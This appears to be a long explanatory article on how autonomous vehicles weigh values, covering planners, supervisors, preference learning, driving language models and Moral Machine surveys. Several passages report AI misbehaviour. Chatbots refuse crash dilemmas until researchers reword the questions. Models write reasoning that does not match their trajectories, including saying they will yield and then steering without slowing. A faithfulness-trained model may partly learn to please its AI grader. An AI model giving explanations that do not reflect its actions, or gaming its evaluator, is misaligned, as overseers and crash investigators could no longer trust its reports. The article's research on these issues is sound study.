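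These thresholds also imply value judgments. If the vehicle had only one chance to ask, an 85% threshold would imply that a needless question is about 5.7 times as bad as a missed one (0.85/0.15). That seems tolerable when the risk is a late arrival, because drivers dislike interruptions. The 70% threshold implies a ratio of about 2.3, which is harder to defend when a missed handover could leave the driver with a few seconds to take the wheel. In practice, the vehicle can update its forecast continuously, so waiting for more confidence often does little harm, but it has less time to wait when an exit is 30 seconds away. Rakow and colleagues use the figures as an illustration and do not derive them from data.

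The same 20 percent tolerance can be applied to the passenger behind the slow bicycle. On a 20-minute trip, it allows a 4-minute delay, which the vehicle would reach after 8 minutes at half speed behind the cyclist. The vehicle could ask the passenger much earlier if it predicted with confidence that the cyclist would stay ahead of it for the whole trip.

### Handing over in time

It is less obvious whom the vehicle should ask. The passenger can say how much a late arrival matters, but has no authority to waive the law or to accept a risk on the cyclist's behalf. A remote operator or fleet manager is more detached, but works for a company that may profit from faster trips. A vehicle with nobody aboard to take over can ask only a remote operator or fleet manager.

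Whoever receives the decision may also answer too late. Rakow and colleagues therefore include a component that estimates how late an answer can arrive and still be useful, and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. It also explains the conflict in a form that suits the recipient. Someone who has just looked up from a book needs to hear that the road ahead is clear and the line is solid, rather than a list of goals and beliefs.

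A vehicle behind the bicycle has an easy fallback, because it can stay where it is. In other cases there is no time to hand over the decision, so any ranking has to be in place beforehand. The AIhub article describes a dog running into the road, which leaves the vehicle a fraction of a second to choose between swerving towards an oncoming car, hitting a roadside barrier and injuring the dog. Factual mistakes can easily enter a ranking of values. The article, for example, counts the first two options as risking only material damage, although a head-on crash could injure people.

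Some vehicles let a person take control at any moment by pressing an emergency button. Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a vehicle that predicts a collision should still hand control back. Its sensors cover all directions and often work better than human eyes in the dark. The person may understand the scene better but may have been doing something else. Aircraft designers have given final authority to the pilot in some planes and to the automation in others.

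The reverse question is when a vehicle should take control from a human driver. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control (and hand it back)?* (2019) presents a design with two reasoning modules. One evaluates whether taking over is right or wrong, and the other whether it is good or bad, including its effect on the driver's autonomy. Both use distance, lane position and speed. Taking over is wrong and bad if all three are low-risk, and right and good if all three are high-risk. Most of the difficulty lies between these extremes, for instance when an alert driver at a safe speed drifts slightly out of the lane.

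Rakow and colleagues describe an architecture for the VODD design and give several examples, but they report no simulation or road test. They say the remaining problems include making decisions in real time, explaining conflicts and defining moral failure.

### A supervisor that tracks people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues have simulated a simpler way to detect conflicts. Their supervising program, introduced earlier with the cyclist case, draws on meaningful human control, an idea the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. On this view, people can control a machine without steering it. One condition, called tracking, is that the machine's behaviour responds to the reasons of the people concerned. Another, called tracing, is that someone who understands the machine can be held responsible for what it does.

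The supervisor turns tracking into its scores for the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. Each score stays at 1 until the vehicle exceeds some limit, and then falls according to the same formula:

score = e^(−0.2 × amount over the limit)

- The driver's score starts to fall once the vehicle has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.
- The cyclist's score multiplies two parts. One falls once the vehicle has spent 5 seconds within 8 metres, and the other falls with every metre that it comes closer than 8.
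- The policymaker's score falls with every metre that the vehicle moves beyond the centre line.

The system replans when any score drops below 0.7. The researchers tested this in one simulated scene, with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the vehicle kept slowing down and speeding up behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With the supervisor, it followed for about 11 seconds, overtook and arrived after 18 seconds.

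Under the formula, a score falls to the alarm threshold of 0.7 when the amount over the limit is −ln(0.7) / 0.2, or about 1.8. The driver's alarm should therefore sound after 11.8 seconds close behind the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues report that it sounded at 11.5 seconds, when the formula gives a score of 0.74, still above the threshold. If the vehicle began the simulation more than 12 metres from the cyclist, the formula would put the alarm later still. The published settings do not exactly reproduce the result, though the gap is small and may come from rounding or the simulation's time steps.

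The same calculation shows that the alarm cannot settle the conflict, because no available plan keeps all three scores above the minimum of 0.7. The policymaker's score falls below 0.7 if the vehicle crosses the line by more than 1.8 metres. The cyclist's score falls below 0.7 if the vehicle comes within about 6.2 metres, which is unavoidable when overtaking on a narrow road. At 2 metres, the cyclist's score is at most 0.30. Waiting takes the driver's score below the minimum, and eventually the cyclist's as well. Under the published rule, the alarm would therefore sound again during the overtaking manoeuvre that it had prompted.

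The vehicle crosses because replanning after the alarm can temporarily lower the penalty for entering the forbidden lane, which the planner normally treats almost like an obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that the trigger "does not resolve value conflicts" and leave the method of choosing to later work. The simulation therefore shows that a supervisor can interrupt a planner that would otherwise follow a bicycle indefinitely, but not that crossing was the right response or that 12 seconds is long enough to wait before breaking the law.

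### Choosing a trajectory after the alarm

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, take up the choice that follows. They use the same three viewpoints to score four trajectories, which overtake with a small, medium or large gap or stay behind. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, no other traffic is coming, and each lane is 3.5 metres wide. The total score for a trajectory T is:

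S(T) = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

Each S is one person's average score over the whole trajectory, each w is the weight given to that person, and B is a factor meant to prevent anyone from being ignored. B equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is zero.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last, which is odd for a method that is supposed to respect the cyclist. Averaging over time is a likely cause. If the cyclist's score is 0.3 for 2 seconds and 1 for the other 18, the average is 0.93, so a brief fright barely lowers it. Waiting lowers the scores for much longer. An average may summarize comfort fairly, but the danger of a close pass depends on its worst moment. A rulebook that ranks safety first would avoid this problem.

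The factor B depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies all four totals by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. If one weight is zero, every total becomes zero and the method cannot choose. B can therefore show that a set of weights is lopsided, but it does not improve how the vehicle treats anyone.

The policymaker's score is also more lenient than it looks. The centre of a vehicle driving along the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres beyond the line. If the formula uses that distance, the policymaker's score is 0.705, just above the minimum. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people, such as police officers, may see compliance as all or nothing. On that view, the score should drop to zero as soon as the vehicle crosses the line.

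Small changes in the weights could abruptly switch the preferred trajectory. The researchers treat this as a reason to make priorities visible, and they suggest that regulators could use the scores to examine a vehicle's plans without seeing its source code. This use of the scores is more convincing than using them to control the car, because an inspector who sees a high total can still ask why the gap was so small.

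### Weighing values at run time

All these designs fix most priorities before the trip. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake for systems that work among people, because preferences differ between individuals and change with the situation. Its example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance good data against battery use, the privacy of nearby residents and the disturbance of wildlife, which may matter more in some seasons than in others.

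One design uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the legal and safety limits that the system may never cross. Soft ethics covers the choices within those limits, where several courses of action may be defensible. Designers would specify how the system collects and updates preferences and detects conflicts, but would not specify the answer in advance. The system would then negotiate a compromise between the people concerned and record its reasons.

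This resembles the moral parliament, except that the bargainers represent people rather than moral views. Road users are not equally able to take part. A passenger can enter preferences in an app before setting off, but a cyclist the vehicle meets for 30 seconds cannot, and neither can a driver still out of sight around a bend. Somebody would have to program a representative for them and decide how hard it bargains. Autili and colleagues recognise that choosing the participants is itself an ethical question, and they also ask how to prevent people from manipulating a system that learns from feedback. They offer a research agenda but no working system.

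Their distinction also doesn't resolve the case of the slow bicycle. If the double yellow line is a hard limit, the vehicle can negotiate only details such as how far behind the cyclist to stay. If the line is a soft limit, the vehicle can weigh the passenger's meeting against it. Negotiation cannot decide which kind of limit the line is, because the system needs that classification before negotiation can begin.

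## Experiments with learned values and language-model reasoning

The planners, rulebooks and supervisors described so far need someone to write down weights, rankings or limits, such as how many minutes of delay justify crossing a double yellow line. With machine learning, engineers can avoid this by training software to agree with people's judgments of a vehicle's choices, or by using a language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Researchers then have to run experiments to find out what the software has learned, because they cannot easily look it up.

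### Learning from comparisons

Most people would struggle to score a manoeuvre out of 100, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. Preference learning makes use of this. Raters compare pairs of outcomes, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score outcomes in a way that fits their choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

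P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The reward model, a neural network, gives each trajectory a score, R. When a rater compares trajectories A and B, equal scores imply a 50% chance that the rater picks A, a one-point lead for A implies 73%, and a three-point lead implies 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Engineers then train a second network, the policy, which tries out actions and shifts towards those that the reward model scores highly.

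If 60 of 100 raters would pass the slow cyclist and 40 would wait, the formula gives passing a lead of about 0.4 points. It would give the same lead if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each chose passing 60% of the time. The method therefore reduces a moral disagreement to a small difference in score. In both cases, a policy that takes the highest-scoring action always passes, so the 40 raters who would wait have no effect on what the vehicle does. The latent class model that Martinho and colleagues used for transport policy at least keeps the groups separate.

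### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied preference learning to crash dilemmas. Their software would override the ordinary planner only when braking could not prevent a collision, and would then choose to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and how many pedestrians stand in each direction. A codebook identifies the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

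Two raters from a college population, neither trained in ethics, compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. The resulting reward model supplied 70% of the policy's reward, and fixed safety rules supplied the rest. After two million training steps, the policy agreed with the casualty-minimising label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers trained the policy on the reward from the safety rules alone, agreement reached 90.3%. The gap is large, but the second figure is the peak of a training curve rather than a test result, so the two are not strictly comparable.

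Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to saving the most people, and that the policy learned this preference faithfully. They connect it to omission bias, a tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. Overfitting, which they themselves blame in one caption, explains the results at least as well. It means that the reward model learned accidental features of the raters' answers along with their preferences. The policy never swerved left but often swerved right, whereas a dislike of swerving should apply to both sides. A program that ignored the scenario and always swerved left would have matched half of the 200 labels.

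These explanations are hard to separate with only two raters, because one rater with an unusual view would make up half the sample. The researchers accept that their finding may not hold beyond these two people. The 42.5% score measures agreement with one rule, so a low score would be a good result if the public, after reflection, rejected that rule.

The study also included a "Kantian" condition, in which the correct answer was always to keep course. The policy learned this reliably, but a program that ignored every input and always kept course would do equally well. Mbrice and colleagues therefore treat the result as a check that their training software works, and do not claim that it shows ethical learning. The condition is also a doubtful reading of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat people merely as a means, because swerving into an empty lane does not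 use anyone. The paper's optional Kantian penalty applies only to swerves that hit a pedestrian, so it does not require the vehicle to keep course in every scenario.

### Crash dilemmas for language models

Researchers can pose crash dilemmas to language models without recruiting new raters, and some have used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom an autonomous vehicle should spare. Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) used them to look for patterns in the moral judgments of ChatGPT and similar models, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) applied the same method on a larger scale. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned agents to hold different normative preferences, then compared their choices with the survey's human answers.

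In the 2025 study's first tests, the models often refused to choose, because their developers had trained them to avoid such questions. Refusing may be sensible for a chatbot, but a vehicle that does nothing keeps its course and hits whoever is there. To get an answer, researchers have to word the question so that the model doesn't refuse, and that wording may affect its choice. The study also warns that safety training has shaped commercial models such as GPT-4o, so an answer may partly reflect a company's policy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well answer differently.

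A greater limitation is that none of these models was driving. The dilemmas, like trolley cases, specify in advance who will die under each option, so a model's answers are weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary traffic.

### Confucian principles on a simulated motorway

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in ordinary traffic, with guidance from Chinese philosophy. A language model extracted keywords from 131 Confucian classics, from the *Analects* to works of the Qing dynasty. The researchers then reduced the 40 most frequent keywords to ten principles relevant to driving: wisdom, righteousness, respect, adaptability, benevolence, courage, moderation, propriety, empathy and trustworthiness.

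While driving, the vehicle retrieves worked examples rather than passages from these books. Bi and colleagues selected 135 traffic scenes from a simulator and had a language model write the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action for each. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, corrected the results. During a drive, the system finds the three stored scenes most like the current one by comparing where the surrounding vehicles are now and where they will be in one second at their present speeds. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses the three examples and a description of the current scene to choose whether to accelerate, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or carry on.

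The team ran each version of the system 200 times at each of three traffic densities. A run counted as a success if the vehicle made 30 decisions without a collision. The speed score is 10 when the vehicle keeps up with the surrounding traffic.

| Version | Success, lightest traffic | Success, medium | Success, densest | Speed score, densest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 8.47 |
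| Same scenes, no principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% | 9.08 |
| Traffic safety rules instead of principles | 88.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 8.82 |
| No principles, but told to drive cautiously | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% | 6.20 |
| No stored scenes | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 8.48 |
| Most successful rival system | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% | 9.17 |

The version without principles also beats the rival systems, so comparing the full system with them overstates the effect of the philosophy. Adding the principles raises success by 5 to 9 percentage points and makes the vehicle slower. With 200 runs per version, the 5-point gain in the densest traffic could be due to chance. The principles seem to do more than make the vehicle cautious, because the vehicle with the cautious instruction drove far more slowly and still crashed more often in medium and dense traffic. Oddly, examples based on safety rules did worse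 in dense traffic than no examples, which suggests that how the examples are written matters a great deal, whichever values they express.

The test measures collisions and speed. A considerate driver and a merely careful one could get the same score, so the test does not show whether the vehicle drove in a Confucian way. Bi and colleagues also used an existing tool to rate 40 decisions, which averaged 4.40 out of 5 for conformity with Confucian values. But all 40 got the top mark for security, so the security ratings did not distinguish between them.

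In the paper's sample decision, the vehicle is 43 metres behind a car that is slowing slightly, and another car is 4 metres ahead in the left lane. The model keeps the vehicle in its lane, and its explanation refers to wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence. The 4-metre gap is reason enough not to move left. The philosophical terms may have guided the decision, or the model may have added them to a decision based only on the distances.

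### From camera images to a trajectory

The same doubt applies to driving models that produce a trajectory directly. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, writes down some reasoning and outputs a path for the vehicle. Alpamayo, a family of such models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is among the best documented. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version, which works as follows:

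1. The model receives recent images from several cameras, a record of the vehicle's own motion and, optionally, a text instruction. It converts them all into tokens, the small units of data that language models process.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason reads the tokens and writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, for example that the vehicle should nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane.
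3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures.
4. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into 64 points, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

The third step uses a method called flow matching. In training, engineers mix a recorded human action, a, with random noise, ε, in varying proportions:

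z = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

The network takes the mixture z as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the human action. At run time, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions to a plausible action. Different noise can lead to different trajectories, which is useful when there is more than one reasonable way to drive.

The model thus learns how to drive, and whatever values its driving expresses, mostly by imitation. If human drivers usually cross the line to pass a slow cyclist, the model will tend to do the same. NVIDIA then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate trajectories, reasoning that another model judges to be good, and actions that match the reasoning.

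*Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a similar model without written reasoning. In simulation, the vehicle left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the model family, gives the reduction in close encounters as 35%. In road tests, the model responded in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the action expert's step-by-step refinement as the remaining bottleneck once engineers have dealt with the delay from reasoning.

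NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026 and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super in August. NVIDIA publishes these results:

| Measure | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Distance from the human path on difficult cases (best of six attempts) | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Driving score in simulation (higher is better) | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
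| Reasoning about unfamiliar scenes (higher is better) | Not given | 0.414 | 0.433 |

Version 2 Super is more than three times the size of version 1.5, but its best path was only half a centimetre closer to the human one. The margins of error on their driving scores also overlap. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 on reasoning about unfamiliar scenes, higher than either. Taking the best of six attempts overstates every version's performance, because a vehicle on the road has to commit to one trajectory without knowing which is best.

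NVIDIA describes these models as teachers, which manufacturers use to train smaller models that fit a vehicle's computer, rather than run in cars themselves. It expects the first production vehicles with the smaller models in late 2026 or early 2027. A smaller model may copy its teacher's trajectories well without keeping the same connection between reasoning and action, so manufacturers would have to test it separately.

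### Whether the reasoning causes the action

NVIDIA promotes the written reasoning as a way to inspect and audit driving decisions. A crash investigator who reads that a car slowed for a pedestrian will naturally assume that the pedestrian was the cause, but this is justified only if the text affects the trajectory, or at least accurately reports what did. The Delft researchers who use the cyclist case as a test bed had already warned that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact.

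Alpamayo's design leaves open whether the planned path depends on the model's written reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access to the model's internal record of the images, past motion and instructions as well as the reasoning, so it can use the text or plan a path directly from the images.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested how much driving models need their written reasoning. They trained several models on about 50,000 samples from real drives, leaving out different information each time. Planning scores hardly changed without the written reasoning but fell sharply without data on the vehicle's own motion and route. A model with neither images nor reasoning did at least as well as one with both, which suggests that these models got much of their score by projecting the vehicle's recent motion forward.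 Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product.

Their experiment compares models trained in different ways and shows that a model can plan well without written reasoning. But a model that does write reasoning might still rely on it. Testing that requires changing the reasoning text in a trained model while keeping everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed what it recommended, for example from nudging left to nudging right, and measured how far the trajectory moved. Because any change of wording can affect a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

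The table gives the average trajectory shift, in metres, for three of the models on the same 349 real driving events.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.22 | Under 0.01 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
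| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

The presence of reasoning text affects AutoVLA, a model from a different research group, more than what the text recommends. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, by contrast, changes when the recommendation changes, so the content of the reasoning has a causal effect. Yet deleting the text affects the trajectory no more than paraphrasing it does. A plausible explanation is that the images normally contain everything the action expert needs, and the text matters mainly when it conflicts with them.

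The strongest edit to Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres on average, which could decide whether the vehicle hits a cyclist. Manalu and colleagues call the link between the reasoning and the path weak because this edit moved the path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, but blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison. A 2.1-metre shift is a good reason to check the reasoning for mistakes, even if the text doesn't fully explain the driving.

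### Words and paths that disagree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models moved in the direction given in their unedited reasoning. AutoVLA ended up on the stated side in 187 of the 202 scenes where its reasoning mentioned left or right. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 such scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

The path AutoVLA takes usually matches its written reasoning, but changing the reasoning has little effect on the path. They probably match because both depend on the same images and driving instructions, so the match is poor evidence that the reasoning caused the action.

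The Alpamayo result may look worse than it is because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended relative to the vehicle's starting position. On a road that bends right, a vehicle could move slightly left within its lane, as stated, and still finish to the right. Alpamayo's statements often concern such small adjustments, whereas AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which is more typical of turns. Measuring movement relative to the lane would be a fairer test.

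In another experiment, the researchers removed an object, such as a vehicle, from the camera images and reran the models. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the text depends on what is in view, but the new trajectory did not always match the new reasoning.

Two other studies add to the doubts, though neither is decisive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about the causes of a vehicle's behavior, such as whether it would still proceed if the light were red. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting trajectories. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while the general model Cosmos-Reason-2 answered 71% correctly. Part of the gap may be due to the scoring, which counted any answer in the wrong format as an error.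 Comparing models also cannot show whether reasoning affects action within one of them. Chembu and colleagues tested this directly by giving Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations, and its path did not change. But they used a single scene, so the hundreds of events in the later study are stronger evidence.

The other study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. An annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Reasoning could therefore have caused the 12% gain that NVIDIA reports on difficult cases even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached any particular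 decision.

### Training for faithful reasoning

Training may strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its driving. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responds much more consistently to changes in its reasoning than the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which was not. Manalu and colleagues treat this as a comparison of training methods within the same design, but NVIDIA lists a newer language model in Alpamayo-1.5, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

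Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model directly for faithfulness. They built a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links in the driving model's output: whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They rewarded the driving model for passing these checks as well as for accurate paths. On drives in Germany, where it had not trained, all five links held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The model trained for faithfulness produced paths that were about 4% less accurate.

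Google's Gemini model supplied Pinocchio's training labels and graded the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that Gemini scores highly. Four human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini's labels on a sample of 100. The researchers also acknowledge that passing every check does not prove faithfulness, since a model could choose a path first and then generate a consistent explanation for it.

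The researchers tested rare situations by using an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 real scenes. The model trained for faithfulness responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and about three. The artificial images may have confused both models, which might do better with real hazards. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

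Whether to yield to a fallen cyclist is also an easy moral question. These experiments check whether a model notices a hazard and acts on its stated reason, in scenes where competent drivers would largely agree about what to do. A model might write that it is waiting behind the slow bicycle because the line is solid, when it is actually copying drivers who waited for oncoming traffic. It would then cross the line once the other lane cleared. Researchers could test this by keeping the scene fixed, changing the stated reason from the law to the traffic, and checking whether the vehicle still waits once the road is empty.

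## Surveys, choice experiments and expert interviews

What software learns from human judgments depends on who made them. The Ethical Decision Head learned from two student raters, and Alpamayo learned mostly from recorded driving. Neither shows what the wider public would accept, so researchers have also asked larger numbers of people what a vehicle should do. Almost all the early surveys were about crash dilemmas, but some later work is closer to ordinary driving.

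### The social dilemma

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of people in the United States between June and November 2015, paying each participant 25 cents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

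Respondents were less favourable to cars that would sacrifice their passengers when asked about buying one. In one survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they would be to buy a car on a 100-point scale. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

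Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that people would do best if everyone cooperated but each has a reason not to. Governments often solve such problems by making cooperation compulsory, as when they require vaccination before school. The participants disliked that solution too, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a rule requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule might lead to more deaths overall by delaying a safer technology.

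A rule about sacrificing passengers could lead to more deaths than it prevents if it puts buyers off. Suppose autonomous cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and the rule would save 10 more people each year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 1,000 years to make up for the lives lost. But the argument assumes that buyers would stay away, and survey answers given on a slider are weak evidence of that. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys like these for a similar reason. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new debate and may not last.

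The surveys also presented every death as certain, whereas Geisslinger's combined planner offers passengers a higher average risk in exchange for less harm to cyclists and pedestrians. The 2015 answers therefore don't show how many people would accept that trade-off.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and others launched a website that tested many more preferences at once. Each dilemma showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they thought was better. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

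Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The website also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, so the researchers could separate the effect of each feature from the others. The young had a 0.49 higher probability of survival than the old. Since each age dilemma set one group against the other, this means respondents chose to save the young about three times in four.

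Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Their preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians over passengers were weak. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of higher status. Among the nearly 493,000 visitors who answered questions about themselves, no preference changed direction with age, gender, education, income, politics or religion.

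### Differences between countries

Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, which also had unusually strong preferences for women and fit people.

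Some of the variation between countries correlates with their economic and legal conditions. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with more unequal incomes distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, and careless clicking would be unlikely to produce them. But the correlations don't show why people in a given country chose as they did.

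The project's website publishes rescaled national scores, which are easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists them for four countries:

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

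On this scale, 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest. Japan's 0.00 therefore means that Japanese visitors had the weakest preference for saving more people, not that they were indifferent to how many died. An engineer who used the figure as a weight in a planner would wrongly make the planner ignore the number of deaths.

### Objections to using the answers as policy

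Visitors to the website chose to take part, so they may differ from the people who will share roads with these vehicles. Awad and colleagues accept this, but reply that recruiting representative samples for nine preferences in so many countries would have been close to impossible. They add that policymakers should not treat the results as "the final word". They wanted governments to follow up with their own public consultations.

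*A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (2021) reviews another objection, that the dilemmas invite people to choose victims by personal features, against the principle of equal rights. Awad and colleagues point out that visitors could ignore those features and follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car carry straight on. That is true, and anyone who did so would have weakened the measured preference for the young. But visitors had no option to say that the car should treat everyone equally, and every choice they made still added to the data on whom to spare.

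The most basic objection is that people's preference for an action does not make it right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this argument and adds that a vehicle built on preference data would inherit the public's biases. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, Awad has said that the experiment was originally meant to be purely descriptive. He and his colleagues also write that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They argue that a government that refuses to favour children, as German guidance requires, should know that it will have to defend this when a vehicle kills a child. This is a good answer because it uses the survey to predict the public's reaction and leaves the moral question open.

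The answer does not cover every use of the data. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) treats about 1.3 million visitors as voters and uses a model of their preferences to choose the outcome of a new dilemma. The objection about facts and values applies in full to that use.

### Asking which considerations matter

The Moral Machine also doesn't show why people make a choice. They may spare a child because a child is less able to jump aside, or because a child has had less of life. The difference matters for a planner because the first reason would also protect a frail 80-year-old. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, therefore asked people to rate the considerations directly. They took their starting list from medical ethics, in which doctors also have to allocate harm and scarce help.

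The 100 participants, recruited on a university campus, read pairs of scenarios. One scenario in each pair was critical, with a high probability of harm, and the other was closer to ordinary driving. Participants rated the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5 and explained their answers. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the ten considerations.

| Consideration | Critical | Non-critical |
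|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Responsibility of the person at risk | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Whether the vehicle obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the vehicle | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

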